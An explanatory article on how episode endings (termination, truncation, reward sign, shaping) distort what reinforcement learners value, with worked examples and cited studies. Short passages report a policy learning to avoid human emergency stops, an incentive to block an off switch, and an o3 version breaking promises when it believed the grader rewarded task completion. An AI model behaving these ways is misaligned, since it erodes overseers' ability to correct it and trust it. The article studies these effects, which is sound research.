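# How outcome-dependent episode endings distort what reinforcement learners come to value

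## What is an episode, and how does its ending enter a value estimate?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. Engineers use it to train walking robots, game-playing programs and language models, and medical statisticians use the same mathematics to compare courses of treatment. Training usually proceeds in episodes, each of which is one run of a task from start to end, such as a game of chess, a robot's attempt to cross a room, or a language model's attempt at a programming problem. Engineers also call an episode a rollout when they generate it as training data.

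An episode may end because the agent finishes the task or fails at it, because a step limit runs out, or because a person presses a stop button. A learning algorithm has to turn each of these events into numbers, and the choice of numbers affects the agent's predictions and behavior. The hardest cases are those where the chance of an early ending depends on how well the episode was going. The agent's predictions can then be wrong, and it can sometimes collect more reward by ending an episode or prolonging it.

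### Rewards, returns and values

At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. It chooses according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in every state.

Take a warehouse robot whose episode lasts three steps. It picks up a parcel (reward 2), crosses a corridor (reward 0) and delivers the parcel (reward 10). The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from there onward. Most algorithms shrink the later rewards by a discount factor, written γ, which lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is

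2 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.9² × 10) = 10.1

The return from the delivery step is 10, and the return from the corridor is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Each return equals the current reward plus γ times the next return, so 2 + 0.9 × 9 gives 10.1 again.

The value of a state is the average return the agent can expect from it under its current policy. If the robot drops the parcel in the corridor on half its runs and earns nothing more on those runs, the value of the corridor is half of 9, or 4.5, although no single run returns 4.5. A policy that dropped the parcel less often would give the corridor a higher value. The agent does not know these averages in advance, so it learns a value estimate, V, its prediction of the return from each state.

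### Learning from complete returns and learning from guesses

Suppose the robot's current estimate for the starting state is 8. After the episode ends, a Monte Carlo method computes the actual return, 10.1, and moves the estimate part of the way toward it. With a step size of one half, the estimate goes from 8 to 9.05.

A bootstrapping method moves the estimate after a single step. It takes the reward that has just arrived, 2, and uses the agent's own estimate for the next state in place of the rewards still to come. If the estimate for the corridor is 7, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3, and the estimate for the start goes from 8 to 8.15. In general, with r for the reward and s′ for the next state,

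target = r + γV(s′)

The difference between the target and the old estimate, here 0.3, is the temporal-difference error.

Monte Carlo learning does not rely on guesses about future rewards, but it needs the whole return, which an unfinished episode does not provide. Bootstrapping can learn from any single step, even in an episode that never finishes, but an error in the estimate for one state affects the estimates for the states before it. Many current algorithms combine the two, using several steps of real reward and then an estimate.

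When the task itself ends, the formula changes to

target = r

because no reward follows. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual convention: an ended episode passes into a state that leads only to itself and yields zero reward forever. Its value is zero by definition, so the agent does not have to learn it. For the warehouse robot, the delivery step has a target of exactly 10, the only target in the chain that contains no guess. Over repeated successful runs this number works its way backward, pulling the corridor's estimate toward 9 and the start's toward 10.1. A mistake in the final target works its way backward too.

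### Termination and truncation

If a walking robot earns a reward of 1 for every step and γ = 0.99, walking forever would give it a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100. If the robot falls, the task ends, and the target for its last step is just that step's reward of 1.

Suppose instead that a timer stops the run after 1,000 steps, while the robot is mid-stride. The robot could have kept walking, so a good estimate for the state it had reached is still 100. The right target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but code that treats the timer as a fall sets the target at 1.

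The fall is a termination, an ending that belongs to the task. The timer causes a truncation, or cut-off, in which something outside the task stops the record while the task could have continued. Both definitions come from Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for a widely used library of training tasks. Older versions of the library reported both events with a single "done" signal. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that the developers split this signal in two because most users had treated the events as identical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks the distinction as the most consequential implementation detail.

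Medical records can break off in the same way. Suppose researchers follow patients through monthly visits to estimate the value of a treatment, and one patient leaves the study after the fourth visit. Her illness continues, but nobody records the later outcomes. Her departure is a truncation (statisticians call it censoring, and use "truncation" for something else), whereas her death would be a termination. A bootstrapping method can use the value estimate for her condition at the last visit in place of the missing outcomes. That works if patients who leave fare about as well as patients with the same records who stay, but it can fail if she left because she felt herself getting worse.

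A time limit can be a termination rather than a truncation, as when a game's own rules end it after ten minutes. The agent then needs to observe the time remaining, because the same position is worth less with five seconds left than with five minutes.

Training programs often collect experience in blocks of fixed length, and a block can end in the middle of an episode. This is easy to confuse with the end of the episode. The episode continues, so learning should still use the value estimate for the next state. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, distinguishes the end of a block from both termination and truncation. It also notes that after a truncation, the next entry in the block belongs to a new episode, so the program cannot use the value stored there and has to obtain the value of the interrupted state separately.

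The designer often has to decide whether an event counts as a termination or a truncation. Gymnasium counts a robot that strays out of bounds as truncated, though a task could just as easily treat leaving the area as failure. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which this choice strongly affected what a policy learned. An expert watched over the policy and pressed an emergency stop when necessary, and the researchers then fine-tuned the policy with reinforcement learning. When they coded each stop as a termination, the policy learned to avoid interventions even though they had set the new reward to zero everywhere. It also drifted from its original behaviour, and its success rate collapsed. According to the paper, the policy loses every reward it could still have collected when an episode terminates, and this loss outweighs everything else. The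 researchers eventually coded the stop as a truncation, which keeps the next state in the calculation.

### Endings as facts, gaps and filters

A timer can affect training in three ways. In a game with a clock, it is part of the task. In a task without one, it cuts off the record of what would have happened next. If engineers discard every run that reaches the limit, the timer determines which runs the learner trains on.

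When the task itself ends at some event, the agent should learn that ending. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on fast autonomous driving, considers the case where a collision ends the episode. When the car hits something, a flag in the formula removes the estimate of future rewards, so the learned value counts only rewards up to the first collision. This value is correct for a task that stops at a crash, but that may not be the right task, since a car that scrapes a barrier can often drive on.

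If the rewards an ending leaves out are positive, the recorded return is too small, by an amount that depends on the discount factor. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds what is missing after n further steps by the largest possible reward times γⁿ/(1 − γ). For the walking robot, the missing part can be as large as 100 when the timer stops it, and the engineers would have to let it walk for about 460 more steps before the bound fell to 1. With γ = 0.9, the missing part is at most 10, and the bound would fall to 1 after 22 more steps.

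The filter is harder to notice because the remaining data can look sound. Suppose easy puzzles take 20 steps, hard ones take 200, and engineers discard every run still unfinished at step 100. Every remaining return is accurate, but the average covers only the easy puzzles, and the agent never learns from a hard one.

Filtering can also happen inside an episode. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) studies a method that cuts off a reasoning agent's run when the agent shows signs of being stuck. To measure the risk of cutting too soon, the researchers forcibly ended a proportion of runs at turn three, when they could have lasted up to ten turns. The more runs they cut, the lower the advantage the algorithm assigned to early exploratory actions.

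The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the agent's baseline prediction. A common way to calculate it is to add up the temporal-difference errors from that action onward, giving later errors less weight. Suppose an early question seems slightly wasteful (an error of −0.2), the next turn brings nothing new (0), and the turn after that goes much better than predicted (+1). If each turn of delay multiplies an error by 0.9, the advantage of the question is −0.2 + 0 + 0.81 = 0.61, and training makes such questions more common. If the run is cut off after the second turn, the advantage is −0.2 and training makes them rarer, even though the question was just as useful.

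### Three senses of "what the learner values"

People who say that an agent "values" something may mean its value estimate, the number it predicts for a state. They may mean the incentive in training, which is the behaviour that earns the highest return under the rewards and endings the designers set up. Or they may mean a disposition, which is what the trained agent does, especially when several possible aims would lead to different actions.

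If someone can switch an agent off, the agent's value estimate may drop when a hand moves toward the switch. We can check that estimate against the returns that follow. Training may also contain an incentive to block the switch, which we can check by comparing the returns of a policy that blocks it and one that doesn't. Neither finding shows that the trained agent would block the switch. It may never have discovered how, or it may have learned another habit that earned the same reward in training, so we have to test the agent to find out.

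In one game experiment, these senses differ within a single system. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it runs rightward past obstacles to a coin. The only incentive was a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere in the level, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

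The system had two parts, a policy that chose the actions and a critic that produced the value estimates. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the policy took the agent through it all 114 times the agent got there. Someone inferring the agent's aim from the value estimates would have predicted that it would stay at the wall. The result comes from one game, but it is enough to show that a value estimate does not establish what an agent is disposed to do.

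The step from incentive to disposition is just as open to doubt. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever led an agent to act as it did, which need not be an interest in reward. An agent that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin may come to put rubbish in bins. If it later learns that a button triggers the reward, it has no obvious reason to press the button. Turner's argument concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, and he had not analysed language models that had already learned a great deal from text. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that quite different motivations can produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours equally.

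Researchers have since found a way to test language models for one such motivation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models do what their developers intend or what they believe the grader, the program that scores their output, will reward. Both motivations lead to the same behaviour when the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and developers who prefer honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

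A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late model's behavior depended on what it believed about the grader, which the existence of a training incentive could not have shown by itself. The test doesn't show whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

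## When does a learner gain by ending an episode, and when by prolonging it?

When an episode terminates, a bootstrapping method counts everything afterwards as zero. The agent therefore gains by ending the episode when continuing has negative value, and by prolonging it when continuing has positive value. For example, ending the episode loses the agent 100 if continuing is worth 100, but gains it 100 if continuing is worth −100.

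### Comparing zero with the alternative

Take a cleaning robot with a discount factor of 0.99 that earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays at work. Working forever is worth 100. Its designers also pay a bonus, B, when it docks at its charger, which ends the episode. If the robot works for k steps and then docks, its return is

100(1 − γᵏ) + γᵏB = 100 − γᵏ(100 − B)

With a bonus of 60, docking at once returns 60, docking after 69 steps returns about 80, and never docking returns 100. For any bonus below 100, the robot collects more the longer it puts off docking. If the bonus is above 100, the robot does best to dock immediately.

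Now suppose the designers want the robot to hurry, so they drop the bonus and give it a reward of −1 for every step until it docks. Falling down the stairs gives a reward of −50 and also ends the episode. Wandering forever is worth −100, so falling is better. Docking is better still if the charger is near. A trip of n steps is worth −100(1 − γⁿ), which is −49.5 for 68 steps and just below −50 for 69. If the charger is 69 or more steps away, the robot does better to fall down the stairs.

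A robot at the start of training may learn to fall even when the charger is close. It hasn't yet found the charger, so its value estimate reflects its current wandering, which yields a lower return than falling. Once it has learned to fall, it may never explore enough to discover that docking yields a higher return still.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the simplest case, in which every step gives the same reward. If that reward is positive, the task is to make the episode last as long as possible, and if it is negative, the task is to end it as soon as possible. Designers deliberately use a positive reward for tasks like balancing a pole and a negative one for tasks like getting out of a maze. The negative reward becomes risky when the episode can also end in failure.

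*DeepMimic* (2018), a method for teaching simulated characters to move, punishes a fall by ending the episode and giving the character zero reward for the remaining time. This discourages falling as long as staying upright earns more than zero. Ending the episode also keeps the training data useful, since most of the early data would otherwise show characters struggling on the ground.

The same rule has the opposite effect when the learner minimizes costs instead of maximizing rewards. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plotted how the total cost of balancing a pendulum varied with the chosen movements. Ending the episode early created a false optimum, where movements had a lower total cost than similar ones because they made the pendulum fail, which stopped further costs. The false optimum disappeared when the researchers used rewards instead of costs, or added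 a bonus for every step the pendulum stayed up. They thought earlier work had underemphasized this danger.

### Adding a constant to every reward

It may seem harmless to add the same number to every reward, since the better action at each step still earns more than the worse one. Suppose an episode lasts T steps and has a return of G. If we add c to every reward, the return becomes

G′ = G + c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = G + c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

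If every episode lasts 200 steps, the added term is the same whatever the agent does. If episodes never end, γᵀ shrinks to zero and every policy gains c/(1 − γ). Neither case changes the ranking of policies.

If the agent's choices affect the episode length T, adding a constant c to every reward can change the ranking. Without discounting, the constant adds c × T to the return. For example, if a 5-step route has a return of 10 and a 20-step route has a return of 8, adding 1 to every reward raises the short route to 15 and the long one to 28. Any constant above 2/15, or about 0.13, reverses the order. A negative constant favours short episodes. Multiplying every reward by a positive number preserves the ranking, because the zero reward after the ending stays at zero and every return is scaled by the same factor.

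Subtracting the average reward from every reward can speed up learning, because the value estimates then start closer to their final values. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, note that researchers had used the technique only on endless tasks because it can change the best policy when episodes end. They fix this by also shifting the endless zero rewards that follow the ending. If we subtract b from every reward, the value after termination becomes −b/(1 − γ).

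The first cleaning robot originally earned 1 per step and 60 for docking, so never docking was better by 40. If we subtract 2 from every reward, it earns −1 per step and 58 for docking. Working forever is now worth −100, so the robot should dock at once. With the remedy, the value after termination is −200, and docking is worth 58 + 0.99 × (−200) = −140. Working forever is again better by 40.

De Asis and colleagues tested the corrected method on a 10-by-10 grid that the agent had to cross. When each step gave a reward of −1, the corrected method learned significantly faster than the ordinary one, and when the only reward came at the end, the two did about equally well. The corrected method also helped in four of five small video games. Without discounting, its formula divides by zero, but an equivalent version that subtracts a single constant at the end of the episode still works.

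### Progress bonuses and the final state

Designers often add rewards for progress, because an agent that earns something only at the goal may take a long time to find it. Such bonuses can backfire if the agent earns more by repeating the same bit of progress than by finishing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number, its potential Φ, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

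F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a state's potential as reward when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves, so it gains nothing by going in circles. Ng and colleagues proved that these bonuses preserve the best policy, and that any other kind of added reward, except the rescaling familiar from utility theory, can change the best policy in some task.

The agent never leaves the final state, however, and so never gives back its potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the bonuses over an episode of N steps. All the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving

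shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The last term is the same for every policy that starts in the same place, but the middle term depends on where and when the episode ends. The middle term shrinks to zero in an endless task with bounded potentials, but in an episodic task it can determine which policy is best.

Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent starts one step from both, in a state with a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, the first ending is worth 0 + 990 = 990 after shaping, and the second is worth 100 + 9.9 = 109.9. Shaping therefore favors the first ending, even though its original reward is lower, and does so for any γ above 10/99.

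The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The two endings are then worth 0 and 100 again, because the bonus on the last step cancels any potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no bonus on the last step, but this fails because the agent then keeps the potential of the second-to-last state. Ng and colleagues had left the bonus undefined in goal states, where the agent takes no actions, but the goal's potential still affects the bonus for the step that leads into it.

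Grześ also sets the potential to zero at time limits, as do Müller and Kudenko. This is right if the learner counts the return as complete when time runs out. If it bootstraps from the interrupted state, the potential should stay. The learner's estimate for that state is its ordinary value minus its potential, which already cancels the potential added by the shaping reward. Setting the added potential to zero would bring the distortion back.

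Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping in which every nonterminal state has the same potential. Setting the terminal potential to zero then produces exactly the correction that De Asis and colleagues use. Müller and Kudenko point out that this correction arrives as one large reward or penalty on the last step, so early in training it can draw the agent toward any ending or drive it away from all of them. They also note that this kind of shaping cannot give the agent a reason to finish if the original rewards don't provide one.

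### A pendulum that does better by falling

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, measured how much the sign of the rewards matters. One task was to balance a double pendulum, two hinged poles on a moving cart, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The original rewards are positive, up to 10 per step. In a second version, Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, which made them negative.

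He trained two learners, one based on SAC (soft actor-critic) and the other on PPO (proximal policy optimization), for 2,000 episodes. He repeated each training run with 12 random seeds, took each trained model's median return over 100 test episodes, and averaged those medians. He compared three ways of handling the end of an episode: assigning the usual value of zero, bootstrapping as though the episode had continued, and applying a new rule that deliberately sets the value low.

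| Learner | Value after the ending | Score, positive rewards | Score, negative rewards |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SAC-based | Zero | 8,662.3 | 35.5 |
| SAC-based | Bootstrap as usual | 9,357.1 | 6,442.9 |
| SAC-based | Deliberately low | 9,358.4 | 8,132.1 |
| PPO-based | Zero | 5,500.9 | 35.6 |
| PPO-based | Bootstrap as usual | 1,030.8 | 61.2 |
| PPO-based | Deliberately low | 8,002.7 | 6,019.9 |

The scores in the last column must be on the original scale, since negative rewards cannot add up to a positive number. A learner can score 35.5 in as few as four steps, since each step earns at most 10 points. The SAC-based learner's scores under the zero rule had a standard deviation of 0.0 across the seeds, so all 12 runs ended in practically the same quick fall. The gap between the other two rules is less certain, because the SAC-based learner's scores with negative rewards varied by thousands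 of points from seed to seed under both.

Kobayashi attributes the falls to overestimation, arguing that zero is too high a value for a failed state when every ordinary state has a negative value. He also writes, citing Ng and colleagues, that adding an offset leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true for endless tasks and for episodes of fixed length, but here the agent controls the length. Suppose the pendulum scores 35.5 in four steps before falling. Subtracting 10 per step makes its return 35.5 − 40 = −4.5. If it balances for all 1,000 steps that the task allows and scores 9,357, its return is 9,357 − 10,000 = −643. Falling is therefore better under the new rewards, and the learner had found a good solution for those rewards, though not for the intended task. The zero is an overestimate only if we treat the fall as an interruption, after which the costs would have continued.

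His own rule begins with the ordinary bootstrapped target, as though the episode had gone on, and subtracts a penalty:

target = r + γV(s′) − penalty

The penalty is never negative. It grows with the gap between the value estimates before and after the last step, and with the gap between the earlier estimate and r/(1 − γ), which is what the agent would get if the last reward repeated forever. With γ = 0.99 and Kobayashi's default setting, the penalty is about an eighth of the sum of the two gaps. If the situation was steady when the episode ended, both gaps are small and the penalty is nearly zero.

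Suppose the value estimate for the robot at the top of the stairs is −100 both before and after the fall. The fall gives a reward of −50, which would be worth −5,000 if repeated forever. The second gap is therefore 4,900, and the penalty is about 603. The target is −50 − 99 − 603 = −752. Under the zero rule, the target was −50, which made the fall look attractive.

The rule does not distinguish success from failure, so it can also undervalue an ending that the designer wants. Kobayashi accepts this, arguing that an agent that keeps exploring after a success does less harm than one that keeps repeating a failure. The drawback appeared in a task that rewarded the agent only while it kept a pole balanced, where the SAC-based learner scored 66 with the new rule and 135 with ordinary bootstrapping, although both scores varied widely between runs. The simulations also applied each rule to time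 limits, so some of the differences in the other tasks may come from treating a time limit as a failure.

He then tried the rules on a real robot, a chain of five actuators that hung from a bar and had to swing in a coordinated way. All rewards were negative, and the episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. The reward did not otherwise depend on the current. In three training runs per rule, the learner with the zero rule learned to fail as fast as possible, and the one that bootstrapped as usual kept overloading the motors. Only the learner with the deliberately low value managed the swing.

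### Paying a robot to stay upright

A simpler remedy is a survival bonus, a constant positive reward for every step on which the episode has not ended. If a walking robot is penalized 1 per step for the energy it uses, a bonus of 2 raises its net reward per step from −1 to 1, so it gains by staying up instead of by falling. The size of the bonus still matters. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. They ran each setting 10 times and left the bonus out of the test scores to compare the results fairly.

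The walker with a bonus of 1 did much better than the other two. The one without a bonus tended to fall forward, and the one with a bonus of 5 balanced on the spot and never took a step.

A large bonus for each step a robot stays upright can stop it from walking. In a simple example, walking earns an extra 2 per step, but a clumsy walker has a 1% chance of falling at each step, which ends the episode, while a robot that stands still never falls. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 1, standing is worth 1/0.01 = 100 and walking is worth 3/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 151. With a bonus of 5, standing is worth 500 and walking only about 352, because the robot loses much more future reward when it falls. A skilled walker that never falls would earn 700, so standing still is not the best policy even with the larger bonus. But the robot has to go through a clumsy stage to become skilled, and during that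 stage it gets more reward by standing still.

The fall forward has a different cause. In the same calculation without a bonus, the clumsy walker's return is about 101 and the standing robot's is 0, so walking is the better policy. Reda and colleagues conclude that the bonus helps the learner discover a basic gait, which is too hard to find without it. They describe both failures as local optima, policies that no small change would improve.

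How the robot controls its body also affects the risk. When the researchers had the policy choose target joint angles instead of torques, the robot could easily find a fixed set of angles that kept it standing and collect the bonus that way. They tested one learning algorithm on fairly simple simulated bodies, and a bonus's effect depends on its size relative to the other rewards, so a bonus of 1 is not a general recommendation.

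In all these cases, a designer wrote the rewards by hand. Some imitation learning methods produce rewards that can only be positive or only negative, which pushes the agent toward long or short episodes in the same way.

### Death in universal agents

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a very general version of the sign effect for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers can use it to prove exactly what an ideal reward maximiser would do.

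In AIXI's models of the world, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next can add up to less than 1. If one observation has a probability of 0.5 and the only other possible one has 0.3, then 0.2 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability of death, meaning that the agent receives no further observations and takes no further actions.

They then proved that the agent values death exactly as it would value a state that gives zero reward forever. This value is zero because a future that does not occur adds nothing to the agent's sum of expected rewards, so nobody has to program it in.

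For an agent that knows its true environment, an action that leads to certain death has a value of 0. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, every other action has a value below 0, and the agent chooses death whenever it can. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but subtracting 1 from every reward makes it the best. If the designer instead wrote death into the environment as an explicit state with its own reward, the subtraction would lower that reward too, and the agent's behaviour would not change.

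The authors tentatively suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent capable enough to be dangerous would destroy itself instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose its own danger. An agent that prefers to end its run might also do a lot of damage in the process, and the theorems don't cover what methods it would use.

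AIXI itself has to learn about its environment, and it cannot learn from its own death. Suppose it compares two theories that differ only in that one includes a 10% risk of death at each step. Every step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky theory by 0.9, so after 50 steps they are about half a percent of what they were. The agent becomes more confident that it is safe even if the risky theory is true. This applies only to dangers it has faced. An agent that has always stayed away from a cliff has no evidence against the theory that jumping would kill it.

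In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that interpreting the missing probability as total ignorance of what comes next is just as natural as interpreting it as death. They calculate expected utility with Choquet integrals, which can handle probabilities that are not fully specified. The standard value function is a special case of this approach, so the same formula can describe either an agent that expects nothing after a certain point or one that has no idea what to expect.

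## Can the moment of ending give away the goal to a learner that imitates?

Engineers often find it easier to demonstrate a task than to write a reward for it. An imitation learner is meant to learn the task from the demonstrations, but the way its own episodes end can also reveal part of the task. If episodes end only when a robot falls over, a learner that receives any positive reward per step can learn to stay upright without seeing an expert walk.

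### A reward that comes from a classifier

In adversarial imitation learning, a second program, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. For each step it estimates D, the probability that the step came from the expert. In each round of training, the agent acts, the discriminator trains on the agent's steps alongside the expert's, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to earn a reward that increases with D.

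Researchers have used several formulas for this reward. With natural logarithms, three of them give these values:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards rise with D, so each is higher for steps that look like the expert's. But D lies between 0 and 1, which makes log D and log(1 − D) both negative. The first reward is therefore always positive and the second always negative. Since the agent receives zero reward after the episode ends, the first formula encourages it to survive and the second encourages it to finish quickly, whatever the expert did.

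Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, give an example with three states. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A second agent goes to the second state, back to the first, to the second again, and only then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from the first state to the second, 2/3 for the step to the goal, and nearly 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With the positive reward and γ = 0.99, the returns are

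expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

An imitating agent can collect more reward by never finishing the task, even if the discriminator makes no mistakes. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) considers an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for every expert action and none for any other. An agent can then follow the expert almost to the goal and alternate between expert and non-expert actions forever. This yields more than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.62, and most designers set γ close to 1.

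Kostrikov and colleagues also tested an untrained discriminator that always output D = 0.5, so every step earned the same reward of 0.69. They used it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly to copy the expert's actions.

### Learning a reward for the ending

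Their remedy is to stop assuming that the ending is worth zero. When an episode ends, the program adds a step into an artificial absorbing state, which leads only to itself, and marks that state with an extra number in the observation. It does this to the expert's episodes as well as the agent's. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert's episodes tend to end there, and its output supplies the reward. If the absorbing state earns rₐ per step, the return from the last ordinary step, with reward r, is

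r + γrₐ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the second term is 99 times rₐ. Suppose the discriminator again outputs D = 0.5 for everything, now including the absorbing state. Every policy then has a return of 0.69/0.01 = 69, however long its episodes last, so a discriminator that can't tell the expert from the learner no longer favours survival. Kostrikov and colleagues tried putting the formula straight into the target, but training was much less stable than when the agent learned the value of the absorbing state by bootstrapping.

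They tested the correction on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People had demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. With the positive reward and no correction, the agent completely failed to learn from 600 demonstrations, but the corrected method learned quickly.

A much larger study found the same bias in the opposite kind of task. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices. In five of their ten tasks, an episode ended early if the robot fell or dropped a pen, so longer episodes went with better behaviour. Without the absorbing state, the positive reward did much better than the others on these tasks. The advantage disappeared when they added the absorbing state, which suggests that much of it had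 come from the survival incentive.

### When bias passes for skill

An agent can score well on a benchmark because it has learned from the expert or because its built-in bias happens to suit the task, and the score alone doesn't show which. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tests designed to separate the two. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or leave for a third state that ends the episode. Each step earns 1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to keep moving between the two states in EarlyTerm+ and to leave in EarlyTerm−. The learner sees demonstrations from an expert that follows the best policy in each test.

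Freire and colleagues ran three published implementations of GAIL, the original adversarial imitation method. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random actions on EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse. Anyone who had run only one of the tests would have ranked the implementations wrongly.

Jena and colleagues made a similar comparison in five small gridworlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode early. The other three also have wrong endings. GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when it opens the blue door, and it succeeds only if it has opened the red one first. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. They trained each method with three random seeds and tested each trained agent on 20 episodes:

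| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, untrained discriminator | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Both signs | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The positive reward kept agents in the gridworld until time ran out. With the negative reward, agents solved Empty perfectly even when the discriminator was untrained, so a perfect score there is no evidence of imitation. In GoToDoor, the same setup led agents to the nearest door. With a trained discriminator, the negative reward still produced shorter episodes than the reward that can take both signs, but fewer successes. The gap in successes in GoToDoor is only about two episodes in 60, so the wider gap in DistShift is better evidence.

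Researchers can repeat the check with an untrained discriminator, its output D fixed at 0.5. If an agent does nearly as well this way as with a trained discriminator, the demonstrations have contributed little to its score.

### Rewards of both signs

The learned absorbing state did badly in GoToDoor, which Jena and colleagues attribute to all endings sharing it. Its observation is all zeros apart from the marker, so it looks the same whether the agent opened the right door or a wrong one. The discriminator can still score the step that opened the door, but the rewards that follow may outweigh the reward for that step. Some of the shortfall may come from Jena and colleagues' version of the method, which they had adapted to a different learning algorithm from the one Kostrikov and colleagues used.

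They recommend log D − log(1 − D), which they call a neutral reward. They again assume an ideal discriminator, which now gives a reward of R for an expert action and −R for any other. An agent that alternates between right and wrong actions gains nothing from the loop, and one that ends the episode with a wrong action gives up the reward for the right one.

The argument assumes that the agent can already follow the expert. A beginner that matches the expert on 20% of its steps earns an average of 0.2R − 0.8R = −0.6R per step, so it loses less if it ends the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues had described this problem two years earlier. At the start of training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's steps from the expert's, so a reward that can take either sign is mostly negative. They found that this kind of reward also needed a learned reward for the absorbing state.

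The bias persists in recent work. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to train simulated drivers on recorded traffic. A car's run ends when it collides or leaves the road. Because the discriminator usually classifies steps correctly, the average reward is negative, and agents often learn to end their runs as soon as possible.

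An earlier version of Konstantinidis and colleagues' system added 5 to every reward. But a more accurate discriminator produces lower rewards, so the same constant gives the cars less reason to avoid a crash. They instead recalculate the constant in every round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. Applying this to the earlier model cut its collision rate from 1.09% to 0.67% on one dataset and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another.

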